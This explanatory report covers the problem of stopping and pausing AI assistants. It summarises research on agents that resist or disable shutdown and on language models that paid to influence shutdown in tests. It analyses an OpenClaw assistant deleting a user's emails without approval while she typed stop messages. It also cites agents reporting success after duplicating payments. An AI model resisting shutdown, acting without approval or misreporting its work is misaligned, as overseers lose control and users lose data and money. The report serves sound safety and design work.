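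### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The argument for deferring assumes that the agent has a sound idea of what its user might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error breaks that assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the message example, a typo might turn −20 into +20. The assistant would then believe that the message is good in every case, and could only interpret a user's "stop" as a mistake.

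Carey's example gives the agent a 10 percent chance of having such a sign error. One of its actions gains 2 points half the time and loses 50 the other half, but the faulty agent counts the loss as a gain of 54. So in 5 percent of games, the agent takes the action and loses 50 points, whatever the human tells it. The average loss from this is 2.5 points per game. No game can gain more than 2 points, so the human does better not to play. Adding an off switch doesn't change this if the agent decides for itself whether to obey.

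If the programmers instead hard-code obedience, the human can get 0.9 points on average, with 1 point when the agent works properly and 0 when it is faulty and the human stops it. But the benefit disappears if the agent can find a way to avoid the situation where the switch works. Carey then tried a simple form of indifference, in which an agent that is shut down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. This keeps the faulty agent under control if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward. If avoiding the switch brings even a tiny gain, for example because the agent can use the switch's hardware for something else, it will do so.

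An agent could also go through a trial period. Milli and colleagues proposed that it obey every order at first, check whether its model predicts those orders, and defer permanently if the model does badly. Carey's counterexample is an agent that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts its orders perfectly, passes the trial, and then carries out the bad action every time.

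Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left errors of this kind to future work. They also warned that their result assumes the off switch is the agent's only source of information about the user's wishes. If the agent has another source, as a personal assistant does in the user's mailbox, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide.

Carey concludes that these theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and asks for a small module, simple enough to verify, that overrides everything else. A stop command that the harness detects by itself comes close to such a module. Carey also requires the agent to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

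### When the agent knows something the user does not

Even when an agent's beliefs are correct and its user never errs, the two may do better if the agent acts without asking, provided each knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues show this with an assistant that has to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether its deletion code is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

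| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code can do little harm, and the user can now infer from being asked that the code is modern. The assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though they both want the same thing.

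The assistant may ask less often when the user knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the user knew only the first digit of the version number. Once the user knew the whole number, the assistant ran one type of code without asking. The extra knowledge let them divide the work better, with fewer questions. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which an assistant that always defers almost never does so once it can send one more kind of message.

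These reversals occur when communication is limited. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. In the file example, a user who knew both the version and the type of code would earn 2 points on average. An approval request that shows only "Run this script?" omits the fact the user needs to decide, so a designer who wants the assistant to ask has to let it explain the request. However, the proof assumes that the user receives this information, and a hurried user may not read the explanation.

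### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) starts from the possibility that developers will fail to make an agent share its user's wishes or reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley suggest that this is hard. Under ordinary assumptions about rational choice, an agent is neutral between a short run and a long one only if it values them exactly equally, so even the slightest improvement to the long run gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

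One of those assumptions is that the agent can rank any two options. People often can't. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to have similar gaps in their preferences. An agent would have preferences between trajectories (whole courses of action, up to shutdown) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

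A "lack of preference" here means that the agent chooses at random. Thornley argues that this would not lead it to resist shutdown half the time, because a real agent never chooses a length outright. Each of its options leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. A competent agent will not give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as a customer who likes all the flavours equally will not bribe an ice cream seller who draws the flavour at random.

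To show how this works even for an agent with a useless goal, Thornley describes one that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Late shutdown | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |
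| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown because it is better in both rows. Unlike the off-switch game, this argument does not require the agent to know or care what its user wants.

It does require that resisting use up some resource, such as time, energy or computing power, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. An agent might still block a stop by accident, for instance by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut it down. An agent might also resist because it would take its survival as evidence that it is powerful and can make more paperclips. Thornley expects this kind of resistance to use few resources, be easy to see and be unlikely to succeed.

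Some critics argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited, because a series of trades could lead it to pay for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to support this.

A more practical objection is that Thornley's agent may be less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a small puzzle in which an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. Thornley's agent chooses between the short and the long run at random, even if the long run would bring in far more coins. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid their taxes. Thornley had answered a similar comparison by pointing out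 that such a person prefers one outcome to the other, while the agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. This defends the agent's logic but doesn't make it more useful, because the user may well have a preference. Someone who wants the Lyon trip booked today would like the assistant to make some effort to keep running until it has finished.

Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting will drop it when its owner says so, because the request changes what it prefers. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes could take a request to shut down as a sign that continuing would do harm. This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, so Carey's objection applies here too. Some language models have acted against shutdown instructions in tests, but Thorstad considers this weak evidence that an agent would ignore a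 request to stop when its actions threatened a catastrophe. However, a personal assistant can do its user real harm without threatening a catastrophe, for example by ignoring a request about forty emails.

### Tests of Thornley's proposal

To train an agent this way, developers reduce its reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to choose the length at random. Thornley and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on simple agents in gridworlds in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose the length at random.

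In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the test to neural networks and then to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On puzzles held back for testing, the neural networks scored 11 or 18 percent higher on usefulness than networks with ordinary training, depending on the learning method. But this measure compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the run length it chose, so it leaves out the drawback that Thorstad describes.

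The language models could also give something up to influence when shutdown occurred, a kind of choice they had not faced in training. Cullen and colleagues report how often the models did so.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

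The apparent near-complete success in the second row applies only if the model always gives its most likely answer. Language models often choose their answers at random according to the probabilities, and on that setting the trained Qwen model would still pay about three times in ten. An agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never pay. Both models are also far smaller than those behind current assistants, and a choice posed in a prompt is very different from a half-finished job in someone's mailbox.

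## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026, an OpenClaw assistant deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's personal emails while she was telling it to stop. Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and first tried it on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then used it on real mail. The assistant was already archiving old messages from some accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

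The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account of what followed, along with her screenshot of the chat. The assistant ran one command after another, with comments describing each step. In one comment it proposed to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list". Another read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, and she couldn't stop the assistant from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the assistant's processes.

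The figure of hundreds of deleted emails comes from the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated. The posts that Willison quotes give no number. The comments mention the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover some of the emails.

The assistant failed twice. It began deleting without approval, and it continued after Yue objected. Her explanation covers only the first failure.

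### How compaction can drop an instruction

Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the assistant lost her original instruction. This is her own diagnosis, and the screenshot shows the deletions but not the compaction.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Compaction keeps a long conversation within that limit by replacing its older part with a summary. OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), in the version from shortly before the incident, describes compaction as automatic by default.

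1. The messages and tool results in a session come close to the limit.
2. The harness can first run a silent "memory flush", in which the model saves lasting notes to disk.
3. OpenClaw condenses the older part of the conversation into a summary and keeps the recent messages as they are.
4. The harness saves the summary in the session's record. From then on, the model receives the summary and the recent messages in place of the full conversation.
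5. The harness may then retry the request that it was working on, using the shortened text.

Suppose the model can take in 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) and each email adds 500. A test inbox of 50 emails uses an eighth of the space, so the instruction at the start of the conversation stays there word for word. A real inbox fills the space after 400 emails. By then the instruction is among the oldest text, and the summary that replaces this text might say only that the user wants old mail sorted and that the assistant has listed what to keep. The summary would be accurate, but the model would no longer have the instruction to wait for approval.

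This would also explain why Yue saw no sign of the problem during weeks of success on the test inbox. A user can learn from a small inbox whether the assistant makes sensible suggestions, but a small inbox never triggers the compaction that removes the instruction. To test for this failure, a user would have to fill the context window, or force a compaction with the /compact command, and then check whether the assistant still asks first.

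The user may not notice a compaction. OpenClaw announced it in the chat only in verbose mode, which shows more of the program's internal activity, although the /status command also gave a count. The loss lasts because every later call in the session starts from the same summary. The full history stays on disk, as a later version of OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains, but the model doesn't receive the original words.

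OpenClaw offers several partial remedies. Users can tell /compact what to focus on, or enable the memory flush so that notes survive, as OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory* advises. The flush helps only if the model saves the instruction. Pruning trims old tool results but not the conversation, so in Yue's case it would have removed bulky lists of emails before it touched her one-line instruction. An approval rule on the delete tool would have survived the compaction.

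Other explanations are possible. For example, the model may have disregarded the instruction while it was still in its context. According to Tom's Hardware, when Yue asked the assistant afterwards what had happened, it said she had a "right to be upset" and gave an explanation. That explanation is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible one whether or not it has access to the real cause.

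### Two routes for a stop message

Compaction doesn't explain why the assistant kept going after 6:01. Yue's objections were recent messages, which compaction leaves intact.

A message that matches the harness's list of stop commands ends the run without involving the model. In the version that introduced the fix described below, a match also stopped any helper agents the session had started. The harness passes any other message to the model as ordinary conversation, during the run or afterwards.

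A setting called the queue mode determines when the model receives new messages. OpenClaw's documentation from January 2026 lists "collect" as the default. In this mode, the harness holds new messages until the run ends, then passes them to the model together. A copy of the documentation in openskynet, a spin-off made after the incident, lists the same default, so "collect" was probably also the default during the incident.

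If Yue used the default, the model would have received "Do not do that" only after it had finished with the inbox. It may therefore have seen no objections while it worked, even though on the screen it appears to read and ignore them, as most accounts say it did. In that case, Liu's explanation that the assistant put its goal above its operator's wishes would be wrong for this part of the incident.

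A different queue mode might not have helped much. In "steer" mode, the harness would have passed her message to the model once the running command finished. But a single command can loop over hundreds of emails, and the comment about looping suggests that the assistant may have written one that did. If so, the model would have received her objection only after the loop ended.

### The old list and the new one

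OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the project's public source code, shows the list of stop phrases in use at the time of the incident and the list that replaced it. Besides the /stop command, the old list had six entries: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The program removed spaces from the beginning and end of a message, converted it to lowercase, and checked whether the whole message was one of those words. It would have recognized "STOP" but not "Stop!", because it didn't remove punctuation.

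None of Yue's messages matched.

| Time | Yue's message | Old list | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No match | No match |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | No match | Stops the run |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Stops the run |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Stops the run |

The last two messages contain the word "stop", but the old rule deliberately didn't look for words inside a message. One of the project's automatic tests required that "stop please" not count as a stop, and the developers had to remove that test to change the rule.

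The new code added fourteen English phrases, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "stop don't do anything", with variants that omit the apostrophe. It also ignores punctuation at the end of a message. At first the list left out "do not do that", and a new test confirmed that the phrase wouldn't stop a run. The developers had added it by version 2026.2.24, whose release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list it along with stop words in nine other languages, such as Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. The changelog in OpenClaw's repository has the same entry.

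Three of the new phrases match Yue's messages word for word, and the release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. The developers very probably had her case in mind, although the notes don't mention her.

The mismatch between her messages and the old list is therefore documented, but its role in the incident is inferred. Yue's installed version and settings are unknown. She can't have been running the corrected release, version 2026.2.22, because OpenClaw (2026) dates it to 23 February, the day Willison quoted her posts. But she could have changed the queue mode, in which case the model may have received her objections and carried on. The harness could also have assigned her messages to a different session from the one deleting mail. Each of these would have produced much the same screenshot.

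Whichever explanation is right, the control failed the first of the five tests. Yue, who works on AI safety, wrote three plain objections in three minutes, and none of them reached a part of the system that acted on it. Sending only "stop" might have ended the run, but an ordinary user has no reason to guess that a one-word message works when a two-word message doesn't.

### Stopping OpenClaw today

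The list has changed again since February. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes "halt" but no longer includes "wait". The page doesn't give a reason, though "wait" is ambiguous. It can mean "stop at once" or introduce an afterthought, as in "wait, also check the spam folder". *Mid-Run Steering* describes a smaller project whose /wait command adds a note to a run without interrupting it.

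If someone sent Yue's four messages today with the default settings, the second should end the run. The first would go to the model as a question, because the default queue mode is now "steer". The mode still determines what happens to every message that isn't on the list.

| Queue mode | What happens to an ordinary message during a run |
|---|---|
| Steer (default) | The model receives it at the next opportunity, while the run continues |
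| Followup | It waits until the run ends and then starts a run of its own |
| Collect | It waits until the run ends, and the harness combines it with other waiting messages where it can |
| Interrupt | It ends the run at once and starts a new one |

Interrupt mode would have stopped the deletions at 6:00 PM, when Yue asked what was going on. It would also end a run whenever the user sent a thank-you or an extra detail, so it suits someone who rarely writes during a task, or who is trying an assistant on real mail for the first time.

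Steering now takes effect sooner than it did in some earlier versions, but how soon depends on whether the model's tool calls run in sequence or in parallel. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, when calls run in sequence, the harness lets the current one finish and skips the rest so that the model can read the new message. When they run in parallel, the harness skips none of them. A user who writes "not the invoices" can therefore stop most of forty sequential deletions, but none if they run in parallel.

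OpenClaw's browser interface also offers a "Send now" link next to a waiting message. Clicking it interrupts the running tools, if they can safely stop, and lets the run continue with the new instruction. Someone writing from WhatsApp doesn't get this link and has to rely on typed messages.

The same guide warns that queuing an ordinary request to stop, or sending it to the model, doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. A recognised stop command is more reliable than the assistant's own "OK, I've stopped" because it reports what it did. But the harness silently ignores commands from unauthorised accounts, as OpenClaw's guide to commands notes, so a user who writes from a second phone number may get no answer.

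Even a recognised stop can leave a program running. An assistant can start a command in the background when it expects it to take a long time, for example to download an archive of old mail. The command then runs as a separate process, and the assistant only checks on it from time to time. If the harness interrupts one of these checks, the assistant stops waiting but the command keeps running.

OpenClaw's instructions say that to end the command, the user should ask the agent to kill the process by its identification number. This relies on the model, which may be the part that is misbehaving. The !stop command can stop background shell jobs, but it is part of a feature for running shell commands from the chat, and that feature is off by default. A user who suspects that something is still running may find it quicker to go to the computer, as Yue did.

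The developers have fixed some other problems with /stop. Shortly after the February release, OpenClaw (2026) added a cutoff to /stop so that the program skips old messages left in the queue. Until a fix in June, /stop did nothing during a long compaction the user had started by command, according to the Openclaw Newsletter (2026).

### The layers at which a user can halt an assistant

A user can intervene at several points between the chat window and the mail provider. The table starts with the one that leaves the most running. Unlike the others, the last one leaves the assistant running but takes away its access.

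| Intervention | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to stop | Nothing by itself | Everything, until the model reads the request and complies |
| A stop phrase or /stop | The current run in that session and the messages waiting there | Background processes, other sessions and scheduled jobs |
| The same, plus killing the background processes | Those processes as well | Other sessions and scheduled jobs |
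| Shutting down OpenClaw on the computer | All its runs and its scheduler | Separate programs that the assistant started |
| Switching off the computer | Everything on that machine | Jobs that an outside service has already accepted |
| Revoking the credentials with the provider | The assistant's access to that account | The assistant, and its access to other accounts |

Restarting the program is not on this list because it may not stop the work. After an orderly restart, OpenClaw prompts a session that was in the middle of a run to resume it, unless the user had explicitly stopped that run. Someone restarting to clear a fault should therefore send the stop command first, or the assistant may resume the unwanted task. Scheduled jobs, including the heartbeat that wakes an assistant at fixed intervals, also resume after a restart.

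The deeper layers depend less on the assistant's cooperation, but they are harder to reach quickly and may stop more than the user wants. Shutting down the program ends the hotel booking as well as the mail job. To switch off the computer, someone must be near it or able to control it remotely, and many people run an assistant like OpenClaw so that they can be elsewhere.

Revoking credentials is the exception, since it usually requires only a browser. Yue could probably have used her phone to cut off the assistant's access to her mailbox through her mail provider's security settings. Few people would think of this while their messages are disappearing, and fewer would know where to find the setting. Users can prepare by saving a link to the right page before giving an assistant access, and by giving the assistant its own credentials so that revoking them doesn't disconnect anything else.

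None of these layers restores what the assistant has already deleted.

### Fixed phrases or interpretation

OpenClaw's developers responded to the incident by lengthening the list of stop phrases. They stressed in the release notes that they had kept the strict rule that the whole message must match a phrase on the list. A longer list will still miss some requests to stop, such as "no no no" or "leave my inbox alone". The developers could instead use a model to detect requests to stop.

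Checking for a fixed phrase takes almost no time, works when the model is busy or confused, and gives the same result every time, so a user can test it in advance. It also rarely stops a run by mistake. If the harness reacted to the word "stop" anywhere in a message, it would abort the run when a user wrote "don't stop until you've done the newsletters" or asked for a hotel near a tram stop.

A language model would understand all of these sentences. But if the same model is also doing the work, it may process the message too late, and whatever led it to delete the mail may also affect how it interprets the objection. A separate, smaller model could avoid both problems by checking each message as it arrives, but it would still make mistakes that the user couldn't predict.

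How cautious such a check should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a message is meant as a stop. Halting the run is the better choice when

p × (cost of a missed stop) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false stop)

Suppose the user needs 30 minutes to repair the damage from a missed stop and 1 minute to restart the task after a false one. Halting is then better whenever p, the probability that the user wants the assistant to stop, is above 1/31, or about 3 percent. "Do not do that" easily passes this threshold, and a worried "What's going on?" during a mass deletion arguably does too.

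The threshold is higher when the interruption itself does damage. If the assistant is halfway through paying for a hotel, a false stop may leave the user unsure whether the payment went through. If a false stop and a missed stop would each lose the user 30 minutes, the harness should halt only if it is more likely than not that the user wants it to stop. Users may also switch off the feature if it often interrupts them by mistake.

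A harness could combine methods. If a message matches a phrase on the list, it could end the run, and if it's unclear whether a message means stop, it could hold the next tool call until the user confirms. This would have protected Yue's inbox at 6:01 even with the old list, provided the harness could also suspend a command already running. A mistaken hold would delay the user by a few seconds, as long as the assistant could continue from where it was.

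Users could also choose their own emergency phrases. GoClaw, a smaller assistant project, allows this and accepts "stop stop stop" as well as a single "stop", according to its guide, *Panic Stop*. Phrases that users choose are easier to remember, but they only help people who set them up before they need them.

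## Pausing a half-finished task and resuming it

Yue stopped her assistant by killing its processes, which ended the work without recording how far it had got. To pause a task and finish it later, the harness has to save enough information for another run to continue it.

Suppose a user wants a trip to Lisbon. At 22:40 the assistant pays €240 for the flight. It then finds a hotel at €300 for two nights. The user approves the hotel but pauses the assistant before it sends the booking, and comes back at 08:00 the next morning.

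### What a checkpoint has to hold

A checkpoint is the saved record from which the task resumes.

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The request, with a limit of €320 for the hotel | The assistant ignores the limit |
| Completed tool calls and their results | The flight payment and booking number | It buys a second flight |
| Calls still waiting for a reply | A payment request that timed out | It never checks whether the payment went through |
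| Approvals, given and pending | The hotel at €300, approved at 22:44 | It asks again, or books without asking |
| Plan | Book the hotel, update the calendar, write to the host | It skips a step |
| Position in the queue | An unread message asking for a quiet room | The message is lost |

Whether a paused task survives a restart or a closed tab depends on where the harness keeps the checkpoint. LangGraph, a framework (ready-made code) for building agents, can hold checkpoints in the program's memory, which a restart erases, or in a database. *Interrupts*, a guide from LangGraph's maker, LangChain, recommends durable storage for real use and says that a paused run waits indefinitely. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* shows developers how to write the state to a file or database, so no server has to keep running while the user decides. With TanStack, a toolkit for web apps, the browser can hold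 the history and send it back with the user's answer. The server then needs no database, but a user who closes the tab could lose the task unless the app also saves the history elsewhere.

A checkpoint is another copy of the user's data. OpenAI warns developers not to put secrets in the saved context, because they travel with it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that LangGraph sets no default limit on how many checkpoints it keeps.

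Frameworks differ in how much they save. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records, such as messages and task progress, while the coding agent Cline also saves the project's files. E2B can save a whole virtual computer, including running programs. None of these checkpoints includes the records held by the airline, the hotel or an online calendar. Restoring a checkpoint from before the assistant bought the flight therefore doesn't cancel the flight, but it may erase the assistant's record of buying it.

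### Why one task becomes two runs

The harness could keep the program running all night, but a restart or an update would then end the task. Frameworks therefore often end the run at the pause and start a new one from the checkpoint. In TanStack, the user sees one turn, but it consists of two runs, the interrupted one and its continuation. AG-UI's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal*, a draft standard for connecting agents to apps, would record a pause as a finished run with the outcome "interrupt".

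To resume a task, the assistant has to load the right checkpoint. LangGraph finds it by thread ID, and a new ID starts with an empty state. A user who opens a new chat in the morning and writes "carry on with Lisbon" may reach an assistant that has no record of the flight. The software can also change overnight, so OpenAI suggests storing its version number with the state and keeping the old version installed next to the new one.

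LangGraph, which divides work into steps called nodes, also resumes from the beginning of the paused node rather than the exact line where it paused. If one node pays for the flight and then asks about the hotel, it pays for the flight again when the user answers. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the question or in a separate node.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks, mostly with simple programs in place of language models, and counted their outside actions in a separate ledger. After an ordinary pause, LangGraph did not repeat nodes it had already completed. But when Khan killed the program just after it had saved a completed task's result, the resumed run did that task again.

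According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without re-running completed work, but it repeated a completed step after a failure. Its internal counter still ended on the correct value, so the duplicate appeared only in the ledger. An assistant with this fault could charge a card twice while its own records looked correct. Another framework, pydantic-graph, avoided duplicates after a crash in the middle of a step only because it could not resume at all.

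### Cancelling tools and sub-agents

A user who gives up on the trip needs to cancel the run, but the harness usually lets the current tool finish even after it recognises a stop command. Agno's *Cancelling a Run* explains that a run stops at the next point where the program checks for cancellation, and that cancelling does not undo effects outside the program. Strands Agents' *v1.0.0-rc.3* (2026) checks before each tool call and never forcibly interrupts a running tool. If the user presses stop while the assistant is paying for the flight, the purchase will probably still go through.

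It makes sense to let a running tool call finish, because cutting the connection doesn't recall a payment request and leaves the harness without the reply. But a tool that hangs could delay the stop indefinitely. CloudWeGo's *Chapter 11* gives developers three options, which they can combine: stopping at the end of the turn, at the next safe point (such as between two tool calls), or immediately. In an example from CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the harness waits five seconds for a safe point, then cancels everything immediately, including nested sub-agents.

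If a sub-agent is booking the hotel, cancelling only the main run could leave the booking in progress. Google's *Cancel agent runs* describes a cancellation signal that the framework passes on to sub-agents, outside tools and the request to the model.

An abandoned task may still need cleaning up. In Restate's *Interrupt & Regenerate*, cancelling a task raises an error at the next step that the system records. The task can catch this error and run clean-up code before it ends. When a new message replaces the task, the example program waits up to 30 seconds for the clean-up before it starts the new task. For the Lisbon trip, clean-up code might release a room on hold and record that the flight is paid for. This code belongs in the harness, since the model may not get another turn.

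Stopping a paused assistant can fail too. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, a user reported that they pressed stop while the coding agent was waiting for approval, but it carried on working. Someone replied that this was a known issue. The AgentScope framework has a separate signal that interrupts a paused agent and discards whatever the agent was waiting for.

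### A payment that may have gone through

Suppose the connection failed at 22:40, just after the assistant sent the flight payment. The airline may or may not have taken the money. A careful assistant looks for the charge before it tries again, but this check doesn't always work.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5 percent of cases, because they checked first. When the service was still processing the original request, they repeated it in 56 percent of cases. For example, an assistant might look for a charge after a minute, find nothing and pay again, before the original payment goes through at 90 seconds.

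Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Until the original payment becomes visible, a check gives the assistant the same result as if the request had been lost. If the assistant always retries a lost request within time T, and a completed charge takes time λ to become visible, it will pay twice whenever the original takes longer than T + λ to go through.

Payment companies solve this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result if the request arrives again, so the customer pays once. When every service in Li's test accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent.

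The retry must carry the same key as the original request, but a language model can't be relied on to reuse it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint from just before a bank transfer. In all ten trials, the agent repeated the transfer because the model wrote a new reference number, so the simulated bank treated the request as new.

AWS recommends computing the key from the content of the request, so that a repeat always produces the same key. But sometimes a user wants the same thing twice. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 30 cases in which an agent did harm while recovering from an error. Matching requests by content would have caught all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of those cases. But across all the recoveries in the study, it would also have matched actions the task required in 30 cases.

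The harness can avoid both problems by creating one key for each intended action and saving it in the checkpoint before sending the request. In Li's tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

Keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours in the older version of its service, and Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. Once a key has expired, reusing it no longer prevents a second payment. An overnight pause is longer than Chargebee's window, and a month's pause is longer than both.

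Checking is more reliable after a long pause. The slowest requests in Li's tests took two hours, so a similar payment sent at 22:40 would be visible by 08:00. After a short interruption, the harness should rely on the key, and after a long one it should look for the charge first. It should not rely on the assistant's report, because agents in Li's tests reported success in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

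### What can change overnight

By morning, the assistant's login to the hotel site may have expired. Asking the user to sign in again is safer than saving the password in the checkpoint file, because anyone who obtained the file would also have the password.

Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes two ways to continue after an agent pauses to ask a question. The app can supply the tool's result ("respond") or run the tool again ("restart"). If a login expires before the tool has booked a hotel, for example, the app should use "restart". OpenAI's guide to its hosted agents adds that an app should restore only the requests that are still pending, since the history also contains old ones.

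The hotel's price may have risen from €300 to €360. If the booking request names only the hotel and the dates, the saved approval could let the booking go through at the new price. Some approvals are even broader. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can let the user approve a tool for the rest of the run, and that approval still applies after the pause.

An approval should therefore specify what the user agreed to and for how long. The harness could accept last night's approval only if all of these hold:

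- The hotel and dates are the same.
- The price is no higher than €300.
- The approval has not expired, for example after an hour.
- The assistant has not already used it.

Otherwise the harness should ask again and show the new price. Genkit doesn't let a restart change the original request, so a new price needs a new request, which can go back to the user for approval.

It is hard to guarantee that an approval is used only once. A user might approve the hotel on a phone and again on a laptop, and two server processes might then resume the task at once. When Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting, and only one claim can succeed.

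Khan also found that if someone answered "yes" at a checkpoint, then returned to it and answered "no", LangGraph could record the "no" but still act on the "yes".

The user's calendar may have changed too. If a colleague has moved a meeting to the day of the flight, the plan in the checkpoint is out of date, even though the harness has restored it perfectly. Before each remaining step, the harness should therefore fetch the facts the step depends on, in this case the calendar, the flight's status and the room's price. The model then has to revise its plan, and the experiments in the next section test whether it does.

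### Undoing, compensating and asking first

A resumed agent can also do damage without repeating an action. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6 percent of the recoveries left harm behind. Two thirds of those repeated an action, while the rest deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

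Most of these runs used older or smaller models, and they began with an error rather than a pause, so the rate may not apply to current assistants. The mix of harms still matters for design, because a rule that checked for repeated calls caught only 41 percent of the harmful recoveries. Trofimov and Novikov recommend also limiting what an agent may change during recovery. For example, in the morning the Lisbon assistant could be allowed to book a hotel but not to buy flights or delete calendar entries.

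If something does go wrong, what the user can recover depends on the action.

| Kind of action | In the example | What can be done afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | A calendar entry, a draft email, a free hold on a room | Remove it |
| Can be compensated for | A refundable flight, a hotel with a cancellation fee | Cancel it and get some or all of the money back |
| Neither | An email to the host, a non-refundable fare | Apologise, or accept the loss |

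Compensation is a new action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. Li counts a duplicate payment as a failure even if the agent later returns the money, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The second charge might, for example, push the card over its limit.

Compensation can also fail. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends that the harness work backwards through the completed actions, try to compensate for each, and tell the user which attempts succeeded, which are still in progress and which need a person to step in. The harness needs an accurate record to do this, because if it relies on the model's recollection, it might refund the user's only flight and leave the duplicate in place.

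A pause can also turn a reversible action into an irreversible one. If the flight is refundable for 24 hours, a user can pause the task overnight and still cancel for a refund in the morning, but not after a week. The assistant should show the user such deadlines before a long pause.

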